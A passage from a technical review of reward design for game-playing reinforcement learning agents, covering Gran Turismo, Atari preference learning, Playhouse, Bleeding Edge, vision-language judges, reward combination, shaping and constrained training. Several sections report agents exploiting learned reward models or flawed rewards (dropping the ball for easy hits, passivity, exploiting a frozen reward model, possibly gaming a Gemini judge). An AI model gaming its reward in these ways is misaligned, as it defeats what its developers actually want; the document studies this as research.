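To check the model's choices, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents without knowing which was which. The model's choices matched theirs 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which the people agreed with one another. With video alone, the match fell to 63%, so the model depended heavily on the numerical data. The filter in step 2 probably helped little, because it needed about 100 earlier comparisons to predict preferences clearly better than chance, and it had only 30 even in the last round.

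The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with GT Sophy, a human player ranked in the top 5% worldwide, and two simpler versions of the system. The tested driver started every race in last place, behind 19 game-controlled cars.

| Method | Runs within the conduct limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to first car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
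| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system with a language model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human player | – | – | 549 m |

The human comments made the biggest difference to conduct. Without them, seven of the ten runs exceeded the limits, even though the model chose between agents almost as reliably as a person. The model could choose the better of two agents without noticing the faults they shared.

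### Limits taken from GT Sophy

Game companies usually ask human experts to judge an agent's sportsmanship before release. Ma and colleagues instead measured how long each agent touched other cars and how long it spent off the course. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the longest time among the five. Any agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

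Setting each limit by the worst of GT Sophy's five agents favours GT Sophy, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because none of the five can exceed it, while a rival that drives just as cleanly can. A sixth agent trained exactly like those five would have a one in six chance of recording the longest contact time of the six, which would disqualify it, and the same chance of recording the longest time off the course. If the two measures are independent, it would fail at least one limit about 31% of the time (1 − (5/6)²). The three runs that beat GT Sophy did so despite this disadvantage.

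Staying within these limits is weak evidence of good sportsmanship, though. One unusually rough GT Sophy agent would loosen them, and a car that gets hit accumulates contact time just as the car that hits it does. Lee and colleagues applied a similar limit when they chose a version of their own agent with less collision time than a human champion's worst result. On Sarthe, that version still spent more time in contact overall than the champion did.

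Ma and colleagues also found that a reward can closely match a good one and still produce worse conduct. They adjusted the weights of the rewards from two weak runs until each reward correlated almost perfectly with the best run's reward. One of the retrained agents finished in better positions but collided more than the researchers expected.

### Tuning the weights from statistics

Even when a developer knows which terms to use, a change to the game can make the old weights unsuitable. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, tested whether a language model could retune them. The researchers, from Electronic Arts and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used a single car on a track with the reward

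r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

where the four f terms measure speed, leaving the road, sideways position and alignment with the track. The goal was to finish laps as fast as possible without leaving the road.

OpenAI's o3 model proposed the weights w. The researchers trained five agents with them, ran each agent 50 times and gave o3 a summary of the results, which it used to propose new weights. A human expert did the same task separately. Both worked only from the earlier weights and statistics such as success rate and average speed, without seeing the car drive.

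| Round | Model: success | Model: left the road | Expert: weight on leaving the road | Expert: success | Expert: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 83.2% | −1 | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 25.2% | −1 | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 32.0% | −10 | 66.0% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 26.4% | −20 | 86.8% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 18.4% | −50 | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 14.8% | −100 | 26.0% | 52.0% |

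The model made most of its progress after seeing one set of results. Its later gains are less certain, since each figure comes from only five trained agents and success dropped in round 2. The expert started badly but was ahead by round 2 and reached a higher peak.

From round 1 onwards, the expert changed only the penalty for leaving the road. Increasing it helped up to −50, but at −100 success collapsed and more than half the attempts ran out of time. Afonso and colleagues report an average of 13 successes out of 50 per agent at −100, with a standard deviation of 21.68. Only one set of five results fits those figures: one agent finished all 50 laps, another finished 15, and three finished none. An agent could still learn to finish every lap under the stronger penalty, but training became unreliable.

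A developer would keep the weights from round 4, so the fairest comparison is between the expert's 93.6% and the model's 80.4%. The model needs no expert, but it can correct only what someone has chosen to measure. For example, these statistics would not show constant swerving if the car stayed on the road.

### When translation works

The Electronic Arts goal was easy to translate because the engine already measured both parts of it. The rule against leaving the track in Gran Turismo is similar. The game counts a car as off the course when three tyres are out of bounds, and the driver's reasons rarely matter. Translation works best when the game's state shows a breach as it happens. A crude rule that penalises some innocent behaviour can also work if the agent can avoid most of those cases without playing worse. GT Sophy's light penalty for any collision became usable once the agent could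 race close to other cars without touching them.

Fault in a collision is much harder to translate into a penalty. Suppose the agent hits the car in front in two races, once because it braked too late and once because the other driver braked for no reason. If the speeds at impact are the same, the rear-end penalty is the same, but a steward who saw the seconds before each crash could blame the agent for the first and the other driver for the second.

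A penalty on contact also depends on how careful the opponent is. If the agent cuts across another car and the driver swerves to avoid a crash, the agent receives no penalty, so it can drive more dangerously against more careful opponents. A developer could add a rule for that case, but Sony AI's hand-written blame rules failed because of gaps like this. A model trained on people's judgements might learn the context without anyone defining it, if it had the labelled incidents that Sony AI lacked.

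## Learning a reward from human comparisons of play

To avoid the shortage of labelled examples that Sony AI faced, a developer has to plan what to show raters, which examples to compare, who should judge them and when to ask for more judgements. Much of the later work on these choices builds on a set of Atari experiments from 2017.

### The 2017 Atari experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether agents could learn Atari games without receiving the score. The agent played, raters compared examples of its play, and the reward model trained on their comparisons, all at the same time.

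Before comparing clips, the contractors played each game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so having more lives left did not by itself make an agent better.

The researchers trained agents on seven games, using 5,500 human comparisons in each. They also trained some agents on the real score and others on *synthetic labels*, which are comparisons made by a program that picks the clip that earned more points. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to the score-trained agents in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came near that level, while in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. Human labels usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as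 well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

The clearest success for human raters was the racing game Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little useful feedback. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. It outperformed an agent trained on the real score with the same kind of learning algorithm. The clearest failure was Q\*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

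Christiano and colleagues also trained an agent in Enduro to drive level with the other cars, a goal that the score does not measure. After the researchers themselves made about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of an episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

The researchers estimated that 5,000 human judgements cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the roughly $25 of computing needed for a day of training.

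### When raters reward the wrong thing

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games, including the hard-to-explore Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. This combination beat imitation alone in most games. Without the recordings, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. If an agent never reaches anything useful, raters have no clips of useful play to choose.

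Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

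Rewarding partial progress is not always harmful, since it helped in Enduro. The difference may be that closing in on a car soon leads to passing it, while an agent can hit a ball again and again without winning a point. Partial credit from raters can therefore lead an agent to keep repeating a rewarded action without getting closer to winning, as rewards from an engine counter can.

Some of the damage came from mistakes in 5% to 10% of the human labels. These mistakes mattered little in most games but hurt badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Most pairs of clips from that game contain no points, so the reward model has few informative comparisons to offset the errors.

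Training also suffered because the comparisons did not record how much better one clip was than the other. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the reward model failed to learn how much more a full rescue is worth than shooting. This was one reason the agents never learned to return to the surface.

### Clips, moments or whole episodes

Short clips suit games in which a second or two is enough to show whether play went well. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, and beyond that, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the rating time.

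Clips are harder to compare when each one shows a different task. DeepMind faced this problem in Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions or asks questions and the other carries them out or answers. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) judged that two such sessions were too different to compare, so their raters watched one session at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room earned a negative one. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute session and 5.1 million in total.

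The researchers turned each mark into a comparison within the same session. A positive mark between two moments means that the rater preferred the later moment, and a negative mark means the earlier one. They ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark in between. From the remaining pairs, a network learned a score U for the session up to any moment, using the Bradley-Terry model. The reward for each step was the change in that score:

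r_t = U(t+1) − U(t)

Suppose U rises from 0 to 0.6 when the agent picks up the duck, reaches 1.0 in the bedroom and falls to 0.3 when the agent drops the duck. The rewards are +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to 0.3, the final value of U minus the first. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it, as long as U returns to the same value each time. It may not, because the network takes the whole history of the session as input.

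The new agent learned from this reward while continuing to imitate people. To test it, people gave it instructions in live five-minute sessions and judged whether it succeeded. They judged it successful 89% of the time, which Abramson and colleagues report as 92% of the success rate of humans in the same role (93% elsewhere in the paper). The human rate, also based on people's judgments, must therefore have been about 96% or 97%.

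The same study included agents trained on rewards from hand-written programs that checked six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or counting. They did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 more varied scenarios taken from sessions with people. Raters' marks also covered requests that no program checked.

When raters mark individual moments, an agent may avoid a step they often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach a later goal. Judging whole episodes avoids this problem but doesn't show which part of the episode was good.

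### Steering an agent to a jump pad

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, compared whole episodes in Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game with teams of four. Players start on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose, and trained it in stages:

1. The agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of test episodes.
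2. It then imitated 300 selected episodes, 100 for each pad, and its success rate rose to 89%, spread fairly evenly over the pads.
3. A program ranked episodes of the agent's play. Reaching the chosen pad beat reaching another pad, which beat reaching none, and within each group faster was better.
4. A reward model learned from those rankings.
5. The agent trained on the reward model's score for each complete episode.

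No person judged the play in step 3, so the experiment tests whether the pipeline works when the labels are correct and consistent. It provides no evidence about what people prefer. A program that can see which pad the agent reached could also have supplied the reward directly.

The reward model reused the image processing that the agent had learned by imitation, and it ranked more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly after training on only about 100 comparisons. Comparing every episode with every other gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so about 15 episodes are enough for 100 comparisons. Human raters could save time in a similar way by ranking several episodes together. Ranking five episodes yields ten comparisons, or two per episode watched, whereas comparing a single pair yields half a comparison per episode. Some of the ten are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C.

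After about a day of play, the agent consistently took the left pad. Training it to take the right pad seemed equally difficult, but success reached only about 40% in the same time because of the agent's earlier training. Only 1% of its episodes that ended at the right pad began from the starting points on the right. About half of all episodes started there, and in those the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. Even a perfect preference reward can only reinforce behaviour that the agent sometimes tries. The researchers solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of episodes that the reward model scored highest.

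### Which pairs, and how many raters

In two studies, asking raters about pairs that are difficult for the reward model was not reliably better than asking about random pairs, though it seems like a more efficient use of raters' time. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit and went back to random pairs.

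A pair that is difficult for the reward model may also be difficult for the rater. In *DAPPER* (2025), a robotics project, an AI model labelled ordinary pairs of videos with only about 60% accuracy, and nearly half the pairs got no label. Choosing pairs that were easier to tell apart improved accuracy by about 20%. The best pairs are probably those that the reward model is unsure about but a rater is not, and disagreement between reward models measures only the reward model's uncertainty.

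Developers must also decide how many people should judge each example. Google DeepMind collected five ratings per video when testing its game agent SIMA 2, because raters did not always agree on whether the agent had succeeded. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. That accuracy is useful for a final test, but in training the same effort could cover five different examples, and a reward model can average out some errors across them. Most of the Playhouse sessions had only one rater.

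### When to collect new labels

The first labels compare clips of an agent that plays badly, so they provide little information about the situations it will reach later. Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play at the start, then collected more throughout training at a gradually falling rate. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gave more weight to the agent's current play.

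When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, because the reward model had learned only part of the game. These agents played very long rallies. The labels in this test were synthetic, so rater error cannot explain the result.

In a more demanding test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than an agent trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose during training while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

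When labelling continued, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips, raters mark it down, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewards it. This depends on raters recognising the exploit in a clip of less than two seconds.

### Why a reward model fails on unfamiliar play

Raters' choices constrain a reward model only on the kinds of play the raters have seen. Suppose the companion bot from the earlier examples always stands close to a teammate when shielding them in the clips. A model that rewards shielding and one that rewards standing close would then predict the raters' choices equally well. If training happens to produce the second model, the bot can collect reward by pressing up against a healthy teammate for the whole match. The raters' choices don't rule this out because none of the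 clips showed that behaviour.

Jelley and colleagues may have seen a mistake like this. Some of their reward models processed images with a random, untrained layer instead of the agent's own. For the right pad, these models got worse with more comparisons and eventually ranked only about 20% of unseen pairs correctly, far below chance. Of the successful episodes, 84% began from the same starting point. The researchers suspect the models learned to prefer short episodes from that starting point rather than episodes that ended at the right pad.

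Training then steers the agent towards such errors. If 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, because its error is what put it at the top. This number is only an illustration, since real behaviours differ in quality and their errors are related. But an agent that searches for high predictions will tend to find overestimates, and a longer or wider search will find larger ones.

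High accuracy on held-out clips is therefore weak protection, because those clips usually come from the same agents as the training clips. The Playhouse researchers describe their reward model as useful only near the current policy. They labelled 55,000 sessions in which people asked the agent to build a tower, trained a new agent, and then labelled another 66,000 sessions with that agent. The agent from the second round built better than the one from the first, and raters scored it above humans on the same task.

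Another way to limit the problem is to penalise the agent during training for choosing actions very different from those of an existing policy, called the *reference policy*. The penalty keeps the agent near play that the reward model has seen, but also limits how much the agent can improve. Jelley and colleagues found the penalty unnecessary for the jump pads, probably because they retrained only the last part of the network. If an agent does exploit the reward model, they recommend adding the penalty or collecting new preferences on the exploiting behaviour.

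### Whether to show the score

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to base its predictions on the score instead of the play. Christiano et al. also hid the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

A hybrid reward gives another reason to hide the score from raters as well. Raters who can see it may choose the clip with more points, and the preference reward will then repeat what the engine already measures. In some games, though, raters need the score to judge a decision, since a risky attack may make sense for a losing team. Neither Atari study compared judgements made with and without the score, so a developer would do well to try both on a small sample.

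Hiding the score also requires care. Ibarz and colleagues once blacked out slightly different areas in the expert recordings and in the agent's play. In the games that depended most on those recordings, this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take images or video with text, can judge far more play than people can. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google's Gemini model scored videos of an agent's play from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on that scored play. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a survival game the agent had not trained on before, the agent's scores rose past 50, the threshold for success, and sometimes exceeded those of human players. However, those scores came from the same kind of judge that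 supplied the reward, so an agent that had learned how to get high scores from Gemini without playing better would also have scored well.

Several projects have measured how closely such judges agree with people. In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) had a model and six people rate progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. The model reported visible events, such as a rising score or a new area, and a fixed rule converted them into a rating. *State World Models* (2026) compared a model's answers with those of human auditors on two questions about whether clips followed written rules. *SWE-Game* (2026) used 1,200 human-labelled statements about games that coding agents had built. The table also includes the Gran Turismo comparisons by Ma and colleagues.

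| Source | What the model judged | Agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese and colleagues | Progress in a game | 90.4% within one level | 93.0% within one level |
| *State World Models* | Two questions about rules | 91.2% and 86.3% | 90.2% and 80.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Which of two agents drove better | 74% | 79% |
| *SWE-Game* | Whether game features worked | About 78%, averaged over working and defective features | – |

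The agreement figures for *PlaySuite* are less impressive than they look, because the agents in that benchmark averaged less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the 60 videos were typical, a judge that always answered 1 would be within one level of people's ratings most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.624 among the six people and 0.605 with the model added. The model therefore fitted in reasonably well with raters who often disagreed with each other. The choice of model also matters, since two others agreed with people within one level only 77% and 81% of the time.

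A program is often a better judge than a vision-language model when it can check the same thing. In *SWE-Game*, programs that ran the games reached 92.6% on the same measure and caught 94% of the defective features, while the video judge caught about 75%. The case for a vision-language judge is therefore strongest for qualities that the engine cannot measure, such as considerate driving. Of the tests in the table, only the one by Ma and colleagues comes close to testing a judge on such qualities.

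Accuracy also varies between tasks within a game. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the small model Phi-3.5-Vision chose the better of two Minecraft images 90% of the time for both milking a cow and shearing a sheep, while a different small model did notably well on fighting a spider, at 85%. The test's correct answers were generated automatically, so these figures do not measure agreement with people.

The order of the options also biases some judges. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that small models chose the second image at least 80% of the time in four robotics tasks. The researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so the models should have chosen the second image about half the time, and at least 30% of their answers must have been wrong. A developer can ask about each pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers, but with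 a bias that strong, this would remove at least 60% of the pairs.

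## Rules for combining the two rewards

A developer who has both an engine reward and a reward model still needs a rule for training on the two together. The simplest rule adds them:

r = r_E + w × r_P

Here r_E is the engine reward, r_P is the preference reward, and w is a weight that the developer chooses. The weight sets how many units of engine reward one unit of preference reward is worth. If the companion bot earns one point per hit, w = 10 makes a unit of preference reward worth ten hits.

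In the earlier example, shooting led to an engine return of 1.81 and a teamwork score of −0.5, while shielding a wounded teammate led to 0.81 and +0.8. If the reward model predicts those scores correctly, the totals are:

- Shoot: 1.81 − 0.5w
- Shield: 0.81 + 0.8w

These are equal when w is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Below that weight the bot learns to shoot, and above it the bot learns to shield. The developer usually can't work out the threshold in advance, because it depends on how many hits the bot gives up by shielding, which varies by situation. The threshold also depends on the scale of each reward. If a game update doubles the points for a hit, the threshold doubles to 1.54, and a bot retrained with w = 1 goes back to shooting. Developers often normalise both rewards before adding them for this reason.

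Some compromises are out of reach at any weight. Suppose the bot can learn three styles of play:

| Style | Hits per match | Teamwork score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 40 | 0 |
| Balanced | 28 | 0.4 |
| Protective | 20 | 1 |

Aggressive play has the highest total when the weight w is below 20, and protective play has the highest when w is above 20. Balanced play never has the highest total. Even at w = 20, it earns 28 + 8 = 36, while the other two each earn 40. A developer who wants the balanced bot therefore can't get it by adjusting w, which only switches the agent from one extreme to the other.

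In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) found that the right weight also depends on the quality of the reward model. They trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its reward was the normalised task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times a normalised preference reward. People compared 350 pairs of paths and marked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or smoothness. The researchers trained some reward models to predict these reasons as well as the choices, and some with a smoothing penalty that discourages very large or abruptly changing predictions. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which agent had produced them.

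| How the reward model learned | Annotators' approval at w = 0.1 | Annotators' approval at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the smoothing penalty | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the smoothing penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Doubling the weight on human preferences made the agent less popular when the reward model had learned from choices only, but more popular when training had included the smoothing penalty. A developer with only the weakest of these reward models might mistake its flaws for a reason to give human preferences almost no weight.

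The robot's two rewards also conflicted very little. In a separate comparison at w = 0.2, adding the preference reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. A weighted sum is much easier to tune in a case like this than when good teamwork halves the number of hits the bot lands.

### Early comparisons: TAMER+RL

Some of the first experiments on combining the two signals used TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses a button to approve or disapprove of its actions. A model, Ĥ, learns to predict that feedback for each action. Knox and Stone tested eight ways for an agent to use Ĥ while learning from an ordinary coded reward in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), then compared the four most successful on a wider set of tests in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012). In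 the table, R is the engine reward, Q is the agent's estimate of the return that follows an action, and β is the weight on the human model.

| Rule | What the agent uses | What Ĥ affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, their name for the weighted sum | R + βĤ | The reward |
| Q augmentation | Q + βĤ | Action choice and learning updates |
| Action biasing | Q + βĤ | Action choice only |
| Control sharing | With probability β, the action that Ĥ rates highest | Action choice only |

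The agents learned two small control tasks, rocking a car back and forth until it can climb a hill and balancing a pole on a moving cart. To succeed fully, a rule had to beat both an agent that learned from the engine reward alone and an agent that only followed Ĥ, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded on both tasks. The weighted sum was the weakest rule overall, and in the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback helped most when it directly influenced the choice of action and did not change the learning updates.

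This ranking doesn't establish which rule is best for a hybrid reward in a game. Knox and Stone treated the engine reward as "flawless" by definition and used human feedback only to help the agent earn more of it. In the 2010 experiments with a weighted sum, the weight on human feedback shrank by 2% after every episode, so 13% of it remained after 100 episodes. If people want the companion bot to give up hits for a teammate, their feedback has to keep influencing it.

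Keeping the human model's influence permanent would expose a weakness of action biasing. The model affects only the agent's current choice, so the agent doesn't plan ahead to reach situations that people like. TAMER assumes that trainers already judge an action by its long-term effects, which would make such planning unnecessary. That assumption may not hold for a reward model trained on two-second clips. With action biasing, the companion bot might shield a wounded teammate right beside it but never learn to stay close in case someone gets hurt.

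A later method, DQN-TAMER, trains one agent on the engine reward and another on human feedback, then averages their policies. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) described it in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* but still considered effective ways of combining the two rewards "yet to be explored".

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping lets a developer add human guidance without changing which policy is best. The developer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. A reward model could supply this score. At each step, the agent receives the engine reward plus

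F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over three steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀ for an episode of T steps. If the final state has a potential of zero, as the method requires, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts from the same state has the same amount added to its return, so their order stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999.

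Suppose the companion bot's potential measures how well it is protecting its teammates, starting at 0.2, and γ is 0.9.

| Behaviour | Potential at each state | Extra reward at each step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield a teammate | 0.2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.7, −0.1, −1 | 0.7 − 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.2 |
| Run ahead and shoot | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.2 |

The bot that shields receives 0.7 straight away but loses all of it by the end. Shooting is still better by exactly one point.

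The immediate feedback can still be useful, because an agent may find a good policy much sooner if it doesn't have to wait for a distant win. Using human judgements only as a potential also limits the harm from bad ones. Used this way, the judgements that made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge could have slowed learning, but they couldn't have made passivity the best policy unless the game's score already favoured it.

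The same guarantee applies to a faulty engine reward. If circling in the lagoon is the best way to score in CoastRunners, it remains the best policy whatever potential people provide. Potential-based shaping cannot make an agent with enough training give up engine reward for style. It is useful for guiding an agent towards a goal that the engine already measures correctly, but not for a human goal that competes with the engine reward.

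The Playhouse reward described earlier was also the change in a learned score, but the researchers did not reset the score to zero at the end of a session, so the agent gained by finishing in a state that the model rated highly.

### Microsoft's designer study

In 2021, Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* described an attempt to use reward shaping to control an agent's style. The agent had to get around two walls on a flat map to reach a goal. When trained to arrive as quickly as possible, it dragged along the walls, which didn't look like how a person would play. The researchers acted as a game designer who wanted a more central path.

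A coded penalty for being close to a wall was an option, but a heavy penalty pushed the agent too far away. The researchers also argued that designers can recognise a style more easily than they can express it mathematically. Once the agent could reach the goal, the researchers used the designer's choices between clips to train a network that predicts a style reward, following the method from the 2017 Atari experiments. The agent then continued training on the task reward plus the style reward.

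The agent reached the desired behaviour after 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 for each Atari game. This agent already knew its task and had to learn only a simple style, and Microsoft Research expected harder styles and environments to need more comparisons. The researchers counted training as successful if the agent kept an acceptable task reward and stayed far enough from the nearest wall on average.

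Their first attempts failed because the style reward outweighed the task reward. With badly chosen weights, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls instead of the goal. The researchers then turned the style reward into a shaping reward by subtracting its value at the previous step. An agent that waits in the open gains nothing under this rule, because its current and previous style rewards are the same. They reported that training was then better at keeping the task reward high while producing the desired style.

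A designer still had to choose a weight with no obvious meaning, so the researchers built a scheduler that adjusts it automatically. The designer sets a floor, the lowest acceptable task reward. In symbols, the rule is

w = w_max × (J − J_min) / (J_start − J_min)

where J is the agent's current task reward, J_start is its reward before style training, and J_min is the floor. The weight stays between 0 and w_max. If the agent starts at 150 and the floor is 110, the style reward has half its maximum weight at a task reward of 130 and no weight at 110.

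The researchers tested five floors for the task reward, from 150 down to 110. In each run, the task reward started at 150 and fell to about the floor. The lower the floor, the farther the agent moved from the walls. With a floor of 150, the agent could not give up any task reward and stayed close to the walls.

A floor can have a meaning designers understand. If an agent loses one point per second, a floor of −15 means it should reach the goal within 15 seconds. *Acting with Style*, a workshop paper by Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) on the same project, gives the example of a racing agent that should drive as recklessly as possible but still finish within 30 seconds. The scheduler reacts to the agent's overall performance, though, so some races could still take longer.

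This small demonstration used a simple map, involved no professional designers, and measured style with a quantity that an engine can compute. A programmer could therefore have used a distance penalty to approximate the preference that the agent learned from the 50 comparisons. We can't tell from them how many comparisons a stealthy or boisterous style would need.

### Why shaping seemed to produce style

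The shaping result is puzzling because the runs with low floors show that staying away from the walls reduced the task reward, and potential-based shaping can't make that loss worthwhile. Aytemiz and colleagues write that shaping "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" but makes that behaviour easier to reach. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the fastest path along the walls is still the best policy, the shaped reward also favours it over a central path.

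Unfinished training is one possible explanation. The theorem describes the best policy, which an agent may reach only after very long training. When this agent steps away from a wall, it receives the shaping reward at once and loses it later. It may adopt a central path early in fine-tuning and still follow it when the developers stop training. Each update to the style network from new comparisons also changes the potentials, which can give the agent another short-term bonus to pursue.

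A missing discount factor could have the same effect. Microsoft Research described subtracting the previous style reward from the current one, without first multiplying the current one by γ. If the agent discounts future rewards, the terms no longer cancel completely. Part of the style reward remains for each state along the way:

(1 − γ) × (Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

With γ = 0.99, about 1% of the original style reward remains, so the result is a weighted sum with a much smaller weight. In the companion bot example, where γ is 0.9, leaving out the discount factor would give shielding a lasting advantage of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 over running ahead. The smaller weight would explain why the agent kept some style. It would also explain why an acceptable weight became easier to find, since an excessive weight on the original reward would have become a modest one.

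A developer could test these explanations by freezing the style network, using the exact formula and training for much longer. If the agent drifts back to the walls, the style depended on stopping early or on the missing γ.

### Constraints with an adaptive multiplier

Microsoft's floor is a simple form of constrained training, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping other quantities within limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general version for game characters at Ubisoft. Their agents maximise the main return J_R, subject to a limit d_k on each unwanted behaviour J_k. The method combines these into

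L = J_R − Σ λ_k (J_k − d_k)

Each λ_k, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the weight on one penalty. The developer sets the limits, and training adjusts the multipliers:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the companion bot may leave a nearby wounded teammate exposed in at most 5% of steps, but currently does so in 25%. With η = 2, the penalty's weight rises by 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. If the rate later falls to 3%, the weight drops by 0.04, and the bot can pay more attention to hitting enemies.

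Roy and colleagues first tried to get a similar result with fixed weights. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tested seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also navigated well |
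| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and navigated well |

An experienced developer would use a smarter search than a grid, but even 49 runs would be too many for most games. With adaptive multipliers, the agent could meet each requirement separately while still doing its task.

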